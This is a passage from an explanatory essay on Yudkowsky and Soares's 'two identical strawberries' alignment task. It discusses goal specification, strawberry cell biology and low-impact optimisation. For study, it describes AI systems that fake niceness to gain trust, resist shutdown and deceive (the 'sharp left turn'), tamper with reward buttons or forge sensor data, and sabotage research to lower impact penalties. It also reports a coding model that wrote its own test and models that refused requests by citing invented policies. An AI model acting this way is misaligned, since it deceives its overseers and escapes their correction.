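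There is still some reason to want an AI that would pass. People may not be able to tell an AI that ignores its limits out of kindness from one that only claims that motive. They could trust the kind one to act freely only if they already had another way to check its motives.

### Strange goals and useful ones

The same critic thought the task was unnatural, and expected it to be far harder than making an AI that fills the future with dogs. Intelligent beings who care about dogs already exist, so some process can produce a mind with that goal. Nobody has met a person whose main purpose in life was to copy one strawberry, and the critic doubted that anyone could raise a child to have that purpose, even with a deep understanding of human motivation.

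"Do nothing else" seemed just as unnatural to the critic, who expected an AI's goals to grow out of habits that worked during training. An agent in a maze might first learn to head for a red exit and later learn to plan a route there. The same habits would start up again in another maze. An AI that had bred one puppy would tend to breed a second, and it would see that it had to survive to do so. The critic found it hard to imagine training a sophisticated mind that would "stop on a dime" after one job.

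The argument from dogs is weaker than it looks. Human affection for dogs shows that minds can come to care about real things in the world, but nobody set out to produce people who loved dogs. Selection favoured the spread of genes, and love of dogs was one of many results. This supports Yudkowsky's point that it is hard to choose a mind's goal in advance.

The argument about habits has a different problem. If trained agents don't stop after one strawberry, the task shows the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to notice. The disagreement is over whether a useful AI needs to be able to stop. An AI that keeps making vaccines may be acceptable, at least while people want more and can still turn it off.

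A defender of the task replied that it was close, in both kind and difficulty, to the jobs that seemed most promising for ending the dangerous period. This directly disputes the critic's claim, which was only that the strawberry task might be significantly harder than those jobs. Neither of them could measure either difficulty, and the answer depends on what the job turns out to be. The comparison is good if an AI has to invent a new technology that its users can't understand and apply it once, but poor if AIs help mainly through many small contributions that people can check.

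Another commenter objected that an AI can't make the strawberries and do literally nothing else, because the atoms have to come from somewhere and even planning uses electricity. The defender thought Yudkowsky meant that the AI shouldn't steer the large-scale state of the world or have a big direct effect on it. The AI could use up materials that people had put in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary. This reading is sensible, though "large-scale" still needs a definition. It also seems closer to what Soares would accept in practice. He is content to call an AGI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and an AI could meet that standard while failing the strawberry task by a wide margin.

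The commenter suggested replacing the task with the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. Anyone could check whether it had affected anything outside the house. The defender answered that this test is too easy, because the robot doesn't need to be very intelligent and people understand every step well enough to steer it by remote control with a camera. The coffee test has the advantage that someone can run it, but we learn little from it about an AI whose plans nobody can follow.

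### Could narrow tools do the engineering?

Making the strawberries may not require a general intelligence either. In another discussion, a commenter argued that people aren't especially confused about what the task would take. To the commenter, it seemed to be a very large number of moderately hard problems that someone would have to solve at scale and then combine. Many of the lessons would apply only to one species, or even to one plant's genome.

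If that is right, a big enough project might make the strawberries with specialised tools. One program could design proteins, another could read microscope images, and a third could control a machine that positions cells, while engineers did the overall planning. No single AI would understand the whole job or be able to build a fortress. The project would then produce the strawberries without showing that anyone can direct a highly capable AI.

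If narrow tools could make the strawberries, that would weaken them as an example more than it would weaken Yudkowsky's argument. He chose them because he thought an AI would have to invent biotechnology to make them, and he could instead choose a job that narrow tools can't do. It matters more whether narrow tools could also do the jobs that people need done. If they could, nobody would have to take the risk of directing a general AI, at least for those jobs. In the 2017 statement of its strategy that Bensinger quoted, MIRI assumed that such tools wouldn't arrive in time. It expected someone to build AGI before any other technology that could end the dangerous period.

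### Understanding a request and acting on it

Today's language models can explain that a person who asks for two strawberries doesn't want a fortress built around them. This seems to weaken the thought experiment, since an AI that understands the request that well would appear to know when to stop.

One part of the problem is easier for a model trained on millions of descriptions of fruit, laboratories and dissatisfied customers, because it starts with much better information about what its users mean. In the 2016 version, the AI had to learn what a strawberry was from a set of examples in front of a webcam.

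Yudkowsky told Harris in 2018 that an AI could "know all there is to know about what is good" and go on making paperclips, so his argument didn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anything. To show how this could happen, he imagined a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would keep growing food and doing research, because both help with production, and they wouldn't become less intelligent or forget what they used to value. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could work just as effectively for paperclips without any payment, because its decisions depended on how many paperclips each plan would produce. The view that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence is called the orthogonality thesis.

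Soares applies this to AI training with a story about an invented company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. It answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour doesn't. It begins to resist being shut down and deceives people when that helps. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

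His explanation is that experience corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its unwanted goals. If an AI has a false idea about chemistry, its experiments will fail whatever it is trying to make, so many kinds of training push it towards the same accurate ways of thinking. The experiments don't correct it for wanting the wrong thing. Soares again compares AI with people, who now understand natural selection but still use contraception and eat for pleasure. For this reason, he says, a language model's skill at moral questions is not much evidence either way about its goals. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

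Several replies to Soares's post question how far the comparison with evolution holds. One commenter pointed out that AI training will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will use at least one of the differences. Soares accepts that human trainers can foresee problems and change their methods, which natural selection can't. The same commenter also asked why an AI would learn to pursue goals coherently, for instance by avoiding shutdown, before or at about the same time as it becomes superhuman at science. If the scientific ability came much earlier, people could use it while the AI was still easy to control.

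Another reply argued that evolution shapes behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems separately learn a model of the world and a measure of what is good, then use both to plan. Such an AI can apply what it has learned about good outcomes to plans it has never tried. The commenter expected this to make good behaviour carry over better than it did in evolution, though "not nearly enough to solve the problem".

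By January 2025 the dispute had produced two opposite slogans, that capabilities generalise further than alignment and that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the case for each and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. People can correct an AI they watch constantly when it strays, but an autonomous one has to rely on the goals it already has. The review is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work. On this analysis the strawberry task is one of the harder cases, because the AI has to invent methods that its supervisors may not understand well enough to correct.

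Optimists also argue that developers won't have to make one great leap. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can find out what went wrong and add the missing material to the next generation's training. One sceptic, who admitted to being uncharitable, replied that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. The argument is a little stronger than that, because a long series of successful steps is some evidence that the next step of the same size will succeed. It is much weaker evidence about a larger step, such as the one from work that people can check to work that they can't.

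Experiments published in 2026 show that a model can learn to do something other than what its users want even when the request is easy to understand. Examples are the coding model that supplied its own test function and the models that Liu and colleagues trained, which refused requests by citing an invented policy. These failures came from flawed rewards and don't show that a model trained with better rewards would go wrong as its abilities grew. But asking the models what a user would like could not have ruled these failures out.

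Soares remains firmly pessimistic. When he and Yudkowsky appeared on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, he argued that nobody was close to pointing an AI in any direction in a way that would last as it matured into a superintelligence. It is hard to say what could change his mind in time. In 2022 he mentioned a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he expected to recognise those thresholds only when he saw them. He conceded that people who are sceptical of his view now are likely to remain so until it is too late.

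### If an AI passed

If an AI made the two strawberries and then stopped, this would prove that it had the ability and refute the claim that a highly capable AI must always go on to seize more resources. According to Soares, it would also show that the designers could direct the AI.

One successful test doesn't justify that conclusion, for a reason Yudkowsky gave Harris. An AI that understands people will realise that they give more resources to an AI they believe is nice. One that really wanted paperclips might therefore make the strawberries, stop as requested and wait for its users to trust it with a factory. Repeating the test wouldn't rule this out, because the AI could pass for the same reason each time. A pass would be stronger evidence if the designers could also explain what each part of the system was working on while it made the strawberries. Under MIRI's 2017 strategy, any AGI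 project must have this kind of understanding of its system.

Passing the test honestly would still leave some problems unsolved. Someone who discussed a safe "strawberry cloner" noted that its designers might still not know how to combine the preferences of different people, or how to extend human values to very strange situations. But the same person thought the task could be useful even if nobody built the cloner, because one can ask how much a safe strawberry maker would depend on solving each problem in alignment research. It would not need a theory of how to weigh one person's wishes against another's, but it would need to distinguish a strawberry from whatever makes its users say "strawberry".

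The thought experiment shows that an AI can have reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources even when its goal is morally uncontroversial. This follows if the AI compares every available plan by how likely it is to put two matching strawberries on the plate. It doesn't follow if the AI settles for an adequate plan or never learned to plan that far ahead, and the thought experiment gives no estimate of which kind of AI people will build. Yudkowsky's figure of 90% or 99% is his judgement of how the work divides up, and he gave no calculation for it.

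## How to specify two identical strawberries

Before an AI can make two identical strawberries, someone has to tell it what counts as a strawberry and what counts as identical. People rarely have to define "strawberry" because they already agree on its meaning well enough for everyday purposes, but even a botanist would have trouble defining when two strawberries are identical.

### The fruit or the button

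In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky points out that trainers who show an AI a strawberry through a webcam want it to learn about the cause of the pixels. An AI whose goal is the pixels themselves can succeed by putting a photograph in front of the webcam.

He develops the problem with two trainers. The chooser puts objects on a pedestal, and the labeller presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. A chain of events connects the fruit to the label: a strawberry grows on a farm, the chooser carries it to the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, recognises it and moves her finger. The trainers intend the label to refer to the fruit, but "things that make the labeller think of a strawberry" and "things that make the button go down" classify the training objects just as well.

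These rules fail when the AI supplies its own objects. It could supply a realistic plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button without needing to fool her.

The rule about the button may fit the training data best. Yudkowsky imagines that the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. An AI could explain that label by the slip, but not by anything about strawberries. He concludes that for a clever enough AI, the most accurate rule will always be "whatever presses the button".

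A learner that also favours simplicity might still choose the fruit. If three of 1,000 objects are mislabelled, it can keep the rule "strawberry" and list the exceptions in about 27 bits. A model of the labeller and her floor would normally take far more. But with a million objects and the same error rate, the list of exceptions grows to about 29,000 bits, while the model of the labeller stays the same size. More training data can therefore lead the learner to choose the button. If an AI has already studied people for other reasons, the model adds almost no extra bits.

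The AI also can't determine by experiment which goal its users intended. If it presses the button with no strawberry in the room, the label comes out positive, which confirms the wrong rule. Giving a third person an override button doesn't solve this, because the AI could fool that person too. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI describe the possible goals to its users and ask which one they meant.

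He also considers a learning algorithm that must relate the label directly to the object, without using its model of the labeller. The AI might still end up predicting her reaction, because it could describe the object in so much detail that the description amounts to such a prediction. Limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well might prevent this. A fair test would include a labeller who makes regular mistakes and would give the AI new ways to reach the button after training.

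Conservatism is a cruder answer. If every strawberry in training came from a supermarket, a conservative AI would buy the same brand from the same shop. That keeps it away from plastic fruit and the button, but no shop sells two identical strawberries.

### A sandwich that fools every sensor

Adding one source of information, the positions of the robot's own joints, was enough to correct the robot that held its block where it only looked to the camera as if it were in the slot. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding sensors will work for highly capable systems. In their example, an AI has to put food in a room and learns from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. It could print a picture of a sandwich for the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button.

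They suggest having the AI learn a short numerical description φ of the state of the world, chosen to predict what it would observe after various actions. The trainers then identify one state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich, perhaps because a person has just brought it in. The AI scores any other state *S* by how close its description is to that one:

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²

The real and the fake sandwich give the same readings now, but they would give different readings if the AI moved the camera, because the fake is a flat picture. A description that predicts this difference has to distinguish the two, so the fake should score lower.

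An AI could get round this by unplugging its sensors and connecting itself to a virtual world it has programmed, where the sandwich looks right from every angle. To rule that out, Taylor and colleagues would consider how the AI got there. Just before the switch, the AI could still turn back and see that the room has no sandwich, so the description of that moment should be far from φ(*G*). If the description can change only slowly, it is still far away just after the switch. For example, if the distance is 10 and the description can move by at most 1 per step, it is still at least 9 away at the first moment in the virtual world. Limiting how fast the description changes wouldn't by itself stop it from reaching φ(*G*) later, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the idea needs more work.

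They saw little reason for an AI to build a virtual world instead of making a sandwich, since the sandwich is easier to make. They thought deception would be more likely if the task were very difficult. An AI asked for one strawberry can easily be honest, because it can buy one. If it were asked for two strawberries that match cell for cell, forging the microscope images would be much easier than making the strawberries.

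### The usual cause of a strawberry

Another approach defines an object as whatever normally causes a certain set of observations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the approach using a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

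Some scientists can observe only two cells of this grid. On 0.01% of steps, the first cell lights up and the second lights up 100 steps later, which is 100 times as often as it would happen by chance. The scientists train a model to predict the readings, then search it for the reason behind the correlation. They find an argument that gliders sometimes form and usually meet nothing between the two cells.

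Given a new pair of flashes, the approach is to look for an argument that explains nearly all of the original correlation but doesn't cover the new pair. If there is one, the new flashes may not come from a glider.

For strawberries, the correlated observations include the shape, red colour, seeds and flavour. ARC works through several cases, assuming that an acceptable argument has to explain 99.9999% of the correlation. A laboratory imitation fails. So does a perfect atomic replica, because its properties occur together due to a copying machine, and almost every strawberry in the training data can be explained without one. Even a fruit from a plant with a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome fails. A field strawberry picked by a robot should pass if the method can distinguish an unusual delivery from an unusual fruit, but ARC hadn't established that it can.

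The replica's failure looked like a bug at first, but ARC came to think that the replica should fail. Someone who asks an AI to move them across town doesn't want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the other end.

That is a good reason for caution about people, but it makes the strawberry task nearly impossible. By this test, an AI that scanned a strawberry and assembled two copies would have put no strawberries on the plate. If the users had any engineered fruit, they could relax the test by adding it to the examples. ARC thinks its approach could also define "identical down to the cellular level", but considers this more complicated and less interesting than recognising a real strawberry.

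### What has to match

The words "not molecular" mean the AI doesn't have to match the positions of more than 10^24 atoms in a large strawberry, but they don't specify which facts about the cells have to agree.

*Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars* (Cheng and Breen, 1992) reports an average of 720,000 cells in ripe fruit of a small variety, 1.96 million in a medium one and 2.94 million in a large one. These counts cover only the red flesh, which is the receptacle, the part of the plant that carries the fruits. The true fruits are the achenes, the 200 or so "seeds" on the surface, as Cal Poly's *Test your strawberry anatomy skills, Part 2* explains.

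Whether the achenes count as part of a strawberry makes a practical difference. According to *Growth of the Strawberry Fruit Related to Flower Ovule Number*, a guide from the University of California's agricultural service (UC ANR), each achene develops from its own fertilised ovule. The flesh of two berries from one plant has the same genes, but each berry normally carries some 200 embryos with different mixtures of genes.

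Matching the number and type of cells doesn't guarantee that they are in the same places. The worm *C. elegans* is the best-known animal that develops by almost exactly the same cell divisions every time. Each hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which biologists can identify by name. Yet *Automated C. elegans embryo alignments reveal brain neuropil position invariance* reports that the placement of the cell bodies varies. Weymer, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in the embryonic cell lineages of Caenorhabditis elegans natural populations*, traced early divisions in 78 embryos and found that their timing also varied, both between and within strains.

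The state of a cell is even harder to specify. *Developmental stochasticity and variation in floral phyllotaxis* explains that cells with the same genes in the same surroundings can differ in how active those genes are. A cell's state consists of molecules, so someone has to decide which molecular differences count as differences at the cellular level. For example, if a cell in one fruit has 10,000 copies of some protein and its partner in the other has 10,400, someone has to decide whether the two cells are identical.

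| Property | A loose standard | A strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Totals within 1% | Every cell has exactly one partner |
| Type | The same share of each type | Every cell has a partner of its own type |
| Position | The same overall layout | Partners within 10 micrometres of the same spot |
| State | Both cells alive | The same genes active at nearly the same level |

These standards are only examples. A mature cell in Cheng and Breen's strawberries was about 200 micrometres across, so the strict standard for position allows an error of a twentieth of a cell's width.

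If the test is too loose, a grocer could pass it by picking two similar strawberries from a crate. Suppose the number of cells per strawberry in a crop has a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. About one pair in 35 would then match to within 1%, so a large crate would contain many matching pairs. The task was chosen because it would require new biotechnology, but a test this loose could be passed without any.

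The request also needs to specify when the two strawberries must be identical. Cheng and Breen found that a strawberry's cells stop dividing by the fifteenth day after flowering and then mainly grow. Once someone picks the fruit, its cells gradually lose water and die, and the order may differ between the two berries. If the berries have to stay identical, an AI has a reason to freeze them solid.

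### Checking without cutting

Cheng and Breen used enzymes to break the flesh apart so that they could count the cells. *Impact of Tissue Decay on Drying Kinetics, Moisture Diffusivity, and Microstructure* (2025) describes freezing strawberry tissue in liquid nitrogen, freeze-drying it for 24 hours and slicing it for an electron microscope. Either procedure would destroy the strawberries, leaving the users with only a report.

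X-ray scanning is gentler, and *Spatial development of transport structures in apple (Malus × domestica Borkh.) fruit* notes that it works on whole fruit without preparation. In *Assessment of ultrasound-assisted vacuum impregnation as a method for modifying cranberries’ quality*, a scan of a whole cranberry took 36 minutes at a resolution of 23 micrometres. That is coarser than the roughly 5 micrometres that *Automatic analysis of the 3-D microstructure of fruit parenchyma tissue* found sufficient to show cell outlines in apple and pear tissue. At 5 micrometres, a cube 3 centimetres on a side contains 216 billion points, which is a lot of data but possible to store.

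X-ray scans mainly distinguish cells from air, so the boundary between two tightly packed cells may be hard to see. The scans also don't show which genes are active. So the users might be able to check the number and position of many cells in an intact fruit, but not the state of those cells.

They could also order ten pairs and dissect nine, chosen at random after the AI had finished. They would find out if the AI had faked every pair, but a single fake pair would escape dissection one time in ten. The scanner and the microscope are also sensors, however, so an AI that could fool a camera and a scale might fool them too.

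### Two new strawberries are enough

As worded, the task requires only that the two strawberries on the plate match each other, though Soares describes it as duplicating a strawberry. The AI could design a strawberry that always grows the same way, and grow two. It doesn't have to map every cell of an existing strawberry, which might destroy it, and then rebuild it.

The commenter who thought the task would break down into many moderately hard problems sketched such a project:

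1. Preserve the plate, since the work could take decades or even centuries.
2. Produce fertilised ovules with identical genes, for instance by crossing two parents that each carry matching copies of every gene.
3. Grow the ovules into fruit in a controlled container, without a parent plant.
4. Reduce the genome to the minimum that still counts as a strawberry, and adapt it to grow in darkness and weightlessness at a constant temperature, with the growth hormone auxin supplied from outside. The cells might divide only when something such as light triggers them.
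5. Correct the design until it grows the same way every time.
6. Grow two and put them on the plate.

The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years, mostly because there would be millions of small facts to discover.

The third step needs adjusting, because its precedent is a system for growing tomato ovaries taken from flowers. A tomato develops from the ovary, but a strawberry's fertilised ovule becomes only an achene, so the project would also have to grow the receptacle. The second step is better suited to strawberries than it looks, because crossing such parents would give all 200 embryos the same genes.

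Another participant objected that growth is chaotic, so the fruit would need internal controllers to correct it as it grows. Plant biology supports the objection. Meyer and Roeder (2014), in *Stochasticity in plant cellular growth and patterning*, conclude that plants often need small random differences between otherwise identical cells, which feedback then amplifies until the cells become different types. Plants can still make matching organs without matching cells. For example, *ROS inhibits microtubule dynamics and cell growth heterogeneity during Arabidopsis sepal morphogenesis* (2026) describes how the sepals of the small plant *Arabidopsis* have a consistent size and shape even though the growth and division of their cells fluctuate. Engineers therefore can't simply borrow a natural mechanism that makes both the organs and their cells match.

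The task requires very high precision. Each division adds one cell, so a strawberry with 2.94 million cells needs about 2.94 million divisions. If one division in a million goes wrong, the pair will contain about six errors. For an even chance of no errors in either fruit, the error rate has to be about one in 8.5 million divisions. Early errors also spread, because a cell that goes wrong when the fruit has only 1,000 cells may have about 3,000 descendants in the ripe berry.

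The commenter agreed that the cells would need steering and suggested using light, which could trigger divisions and also release auxin from an inactive "caged" form at chosen points. The corrections would probably have to be finer than a single cell, because small differences in size or shape would grow over later divisions. It would also be hard to reach cells a centimetre deep in opaque flesh. The commenter expected parts of the plan to fail and researchers to find better ones as they worked, so the estimate of 100,000 person-years is very rough.

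### Printing the cells in place

The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky had imagined something more like bioprinting, in which a machine deposits living cells to build a tissue. Most bioprinters have a resolution of 50–100 micrometres, which *Advances and applications of organ-on-a-chip technology* (2026) calls inadequate for positioning single cells. *Critical Systematic Review of 3D Bioprinting in Biomedicine* (2025) concludes that bioprinting hasn't fulfilled its early promise, partly because machines can't place cells precisely enough.

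Strawberry cells are bigger than that resolution, but they are too big to fit in the droplets from a typical thermal inkjet printer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inkjet and Related Printing Technologies for Plant Systems*, give a maximum droplet volume of about 180 picolitres. A mature cell has a volume of about 6 nanolitres, more than 30 times that maximum. Cells at flowering have only a twelfth of the volume of a mature cell, but they are still too big.

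Piezoelectric printers, which use a pressure pulse instead of heat, can make droplets in the nanolitre range. At 1,000 droplets a second, with one cell in each, one could deposit 2.94 million cells in about 49 minutes. This is fast enough, but too few cells might survive. In studies of mammalian cells, 82–96% were alive immediately after this kind of printing. Even at 96%, nearly 118,000 cells in a large strawberry would die, and they would not be the same ones in both fruits. Wang and colleagues caution that plant cells may respond differently, since their rigid walls may protect them but their size and large internal compartments make them vulnerable. So far, researchers have demonstrated inks containing living plant cells or algae mainly in microalgal and suspension systems, not in printed whole-plant structures.

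Medical bioprinting is further along. Tissue more than 1–2 millimetres thick generally needs a blood supply, and *Additive Manufacturing of Engineered Tissue Constructs* (2026) describes making stable capillary networks as a major unresolved problem. In August 2026, the University of Notre Dame's *Researchers develop groundbreaking method for printing blood capillary networks* announced channels less than 10 micrometres wide. The researchers print fine gelatin threads inside a gel, then melt them out with warm water. A printed strawberry would also need a vascular system, including a strand from its centre to every achene.

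A month earlier, *Space medicine breakthrough?* (Dossett, 2026) reported that Auxilium Biotechnologies had produced kidney and liver tissue in space for the first time. That is a small step towards the weightless growing chamber in the commenter's plan.

Neither project aims at cell-for-cell repetition. In the Notre Dame work, the cells attached to the channel walls and spread along them on their own. This is an advantage for medicine, because a patient needs a working kidney, which doesn't have to match another kidney cell for cell. Medical research may therefore keep improving without providing the precision that the strawberry task requires.

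### A narrow concept of a matching pair

How much would a conservative concept help with all this? The calculation below is a worked illustration, not a published result.

Suppose the trainers show an AI 1,000 ordinary strawberries. A conservative concept of "strawberry", in Yudkowsky's sense, would exclude plastic, poisoned and pinhead-sized strawberries, as long as the concept applies to the fruit itself and not to pictures of it.

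Conservative concept learning doesn't help specify "identical". The 1,000 example strawberries form 499,500 pairs, and no pair matches. A narrow concept of a pair of strawberries could therefore require the two to differ, just as a narrow concept of a burrito requires the absence of ricin. The users want something outside their examples, so they have to specify the match separately.

If a strawberry has 10 million cells, a generous round number, and each cell varies naturally in one yes-or-no feature, independently of the others, then two natural strawberries match with a probability of 2^−10,000,000. By Taylor's measure, a system that makes natural strawberries, but only in matching pairs, has 10 million bits of unnaturalness. The guarantee derived for printed burritos would then allow expected harm to rise by a factor of 2^10,000,000, a number with about three million digits, so the guarantee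 rules out nothing.

Real cells don't vary independently, since neighbours tend to be alike. But even if 100 independent features accounted for all the variation, the factor would be about 10^30, which is still too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Judging each fruit alone works much better. The AI could take its first strawberry from the natural distribution and make the second to match. Considered separately, each is then exactly as likely as an ordinary strawberry to be any given strawberry, so each has zero bits of unnaturalness. Suppose one natural strawberry in ten million is lethal and two people each eat one of the matching pair. The expected number of deaths is the same as with an ordinary pair, but the deaths now come together, so the chance that both people die rises from one in 10^14 to one in ten million.

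This repair doesn't suit the commenter's plan. A design that grows the same way every time produces one particular strawberry over and over, so each fruit has 10 million bits of unnaturalness even when judged alone. The fruit would also have a stripped-down genome, unlike any shop strawberry. An ordinary strawberry and its copy are the pair closest to the natural distribution.

Copying also needs stranger tools than the other methods. A commenter on Taylor's post rejected cloning an example burrito because it would take nanotechnology. The commenter didn't think users could simply forbid nanotechnology, because they would have trouble defining it without examples and would overlook similar technologies that nobody had thought of.

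A narrow concept of a strawberry doesn't limit how the AI makes one, so the users would have to rely on conservative planning for that. A conservative planner would favor the slow route of crossing plants and growing tissue in a dish, because both are ordinary laboratory work, but the resulting fruit would fall outside the narrow concept. The users would have to accept either an odd strawberry made by mostly familiar steps or an ordinary one made by unfamiliar machinery. The odd strawberry seems the better choice, because nobody has to eat it and a machine that can rebuild living tissue cell by cell could do far more damage.

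## Making the strawberries and doing nothing else

An AI cannot literally do nothing else, since any way of making the strawberries uses materials and energy. Two strawberries that match cell for cell would also be a scientific sensation, and other laboratories would soon try to copy the method. To prevent that, the AI would have to hide the strawberries from the people who asked for them.

So "nothing else" has to allow some effects and forbid others. A list of forbidden effects would have gaps, as a list of poisons in burritos would. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should avoid all *large* effects, or check them with its users. He hopes that "big impact" will be a simpler concept than "bad impact", which depends on nearly everything people value. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its users might approve of a plan to rent computers and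 search widely for remedies, but not of one that spreads robotic laboratories everywhere and damages the biosphere. A measure of impact might distinguish the two plans without any theory of why the biosphere matters.

The amount of material an action moves is a poor measure of its impact. Filling a football stadium with supplies for the strawberry project would move thousands of tonnes, while releasing an engineered virus might move less than a gram. An impact measure has to account for an action's later consequences, and designers have to decide what to compare those consequences with.

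### Compared with what?

Suppose a robot has to paint a living room while the owner is at work. The simplest rule penalises every change to the house since that morning, apart from the paint. When the owner comes home, drops a coat on a chair and starts cooking, the house changes, so the robot gets a better score if it locks the owner out. On a larger scale, Yudkowsky warns that an AI might freeze everything within its reach to keep it from changing.

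A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The owner comes home in that world too, so the coat and the cooking no longer count against the robot, but locking the door does. However, the AI now has to predict a world that never happens, and it has new ways to go wrong.

An AI that tries to keep the world close to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing has a reason to hide its success. In that world, nobody would be calling journalists about two identical strawberries, so the AI has a reason to stop people from noticing them. Similarly, the car-painting AI might alter people's brains so that they don't notice the new colour.

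An AI penalized for its impact might also undo the good that the task was supposed to do. Suppose the users want the strawberries because the same technique could grow replacement organs. Some patients would die without the AI, so their survival counts as part of its impact. Once the strawberries are on the plate, the AI could lower its penalty by sabotaging the organ research. Yudkowsky lists such "offsetting actions" among the things a low-impact AI must not do.

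Researchers have tried to remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing *from that moment on*. After the strawberries exist, the organ research is part of what happens if the AI does nothing more, so the AI has no reason to interfere. But this also weakens its reason to clean up after itself. Suppose the AI opens a valve to fill a growing tank. A minute later, doing nothing would cause a flood, so closing the valve counts as a large impact. The designers want the AI to prevent the flood but leave the medical research alone, and this comparison treats stopping either one as interference.

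### Counting lost options

Another approach is to measure what the AI makes impossible. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018, which penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that it could otherwise have reached. Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, which instead considers how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. For an action *a* and *n* such goals, a simple version of their penalty is

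penalty(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*V*ᵢ(after *a*) − *V*ᵢ(after doing nothing)|

where *V*ᵢ is the best score the agent could still get on goal *i*. The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, from its reward for the task.

A three-by-three grid room illustrates both methods. A box stands on the centre square, and a robot on the top middle square has to reach the bottom middle one. The robot can push the box but can't pull it. It can walk round the box in four moves: left, down, down, right. It can also push the box down against the wall, step left and down, and then push the box right into the corner, which also takes four moves. If only the number of moves affects its score, the robot has no reason to prefer either route.

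| Position of the box | Squares the box can still occupy | Arrangements of box and robot still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 72 |
| Middle of a wall | 3 | 24 |
| Corner | 1 | 8 |

Suppose there are nine other goals, one for getting the box onto each square, and each scores 1 if it is still achievable and 0 if it isn't. The first push reduces the number of achievable goals from nine to three, for a penalty of 6/9. The second reduces it from three to one and adds 2/9, for a total of 8/9. Walking round the box incurs no penalty, so the robot leaves the box alone for any positive λ. Relative reachability also gives a penalty of 8/9, because the robot can no longer reach 64 of the 72 arrangements.

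The two methods differ when the robot gains options. Suppose the box is already in the corner and the robot picks up a hook that lets it pull the box. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so the penalty is zero. Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses, and it gives a penalty of 8/9 because the robot can now put the box anywhere. Turner wanted the penalty to discourage an agent from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

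That is a problem for the strawberry task, which requires powerful new biotechnology. An AI that invents such technology gains the ability to do many other things. If λ is high enough to prevent that gain, the AI will not make the strawberries. If λ is low enough to allow the invention, it may also allow other gains in power that help with the strawberries, such as taking over a second laboratory.

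Early small-scale experiments were encouraging. In 2020, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a game based on the same sort of grid as the gliders, in which an agent can wreck patterns that have nothing to do with its job. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many of these side effects, because wrecking the surroundings tends to change what an agent can achieve, whatever its goal.

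Armstrong found a loophole that the grid experiments didn't test. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent could build a second machine that holds all the new power while keeping its own abilities as they would have been otherwise. Designers could count the second machine's abilities too, but they would have to define which machines belong to the agent.

Counting options is also much harder outside a grid. A person who picks a strawberry can't put it back on the plant, and the exact arrangement of molecules in a room never recurs. If every lost arrangement counts equally, all actions are about equally bad, so someone has to say which options matter. This is Wentworth's objection again, and it brings back part of the complexity Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

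### Good enough, and then stop

An AI with a perfect measure of impact could still try too hard to minimise it. It might spend years reducing the laboratory's waste heat, or find some bizarre plan that scores slightly closer to zero. Yudkowsky wants an AI that makes its impact fairly small, decides that it has finished and stops. He calls this mild optimisation, and treats it as a separate problem from low impact because the AI also needs to be mild about minimising its impact.

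Suppose, for example, that the AI has made the strawberries and is 99% sure that they match, and that each new inspection removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. The first inspection raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so the AI, like the robot with the cauldron, never has a reason to stop and may build better microscopes to keep checking.

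Penalizing effort gives the AI a reason to stop. If the penalty for each inspection is equivalent to 0.05 percentage points, only the first two are worthwhile. But the AI still benefits from any effort that the penalty doesn't cover. It might persuade the laboratory's staff to do the inspections, or build a machine that does them without adding to the AI's penalty.

A fixed target has a similar flaw. An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success could make a single inspection and stop. It could instead cover the country with inspection stations, since that plan meets the target too. It might also rewrite itself as an AI that maximises its score. In Yudkowsky's terms, the design isn't "reflectively stable", because the AI may approve changes that remove the limit its designers gave it. A quantilizer avoids some of this, but it needs a trusted distribution of plans, and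 no one has one for making identical strawberries.

### A stop button for the whole plan

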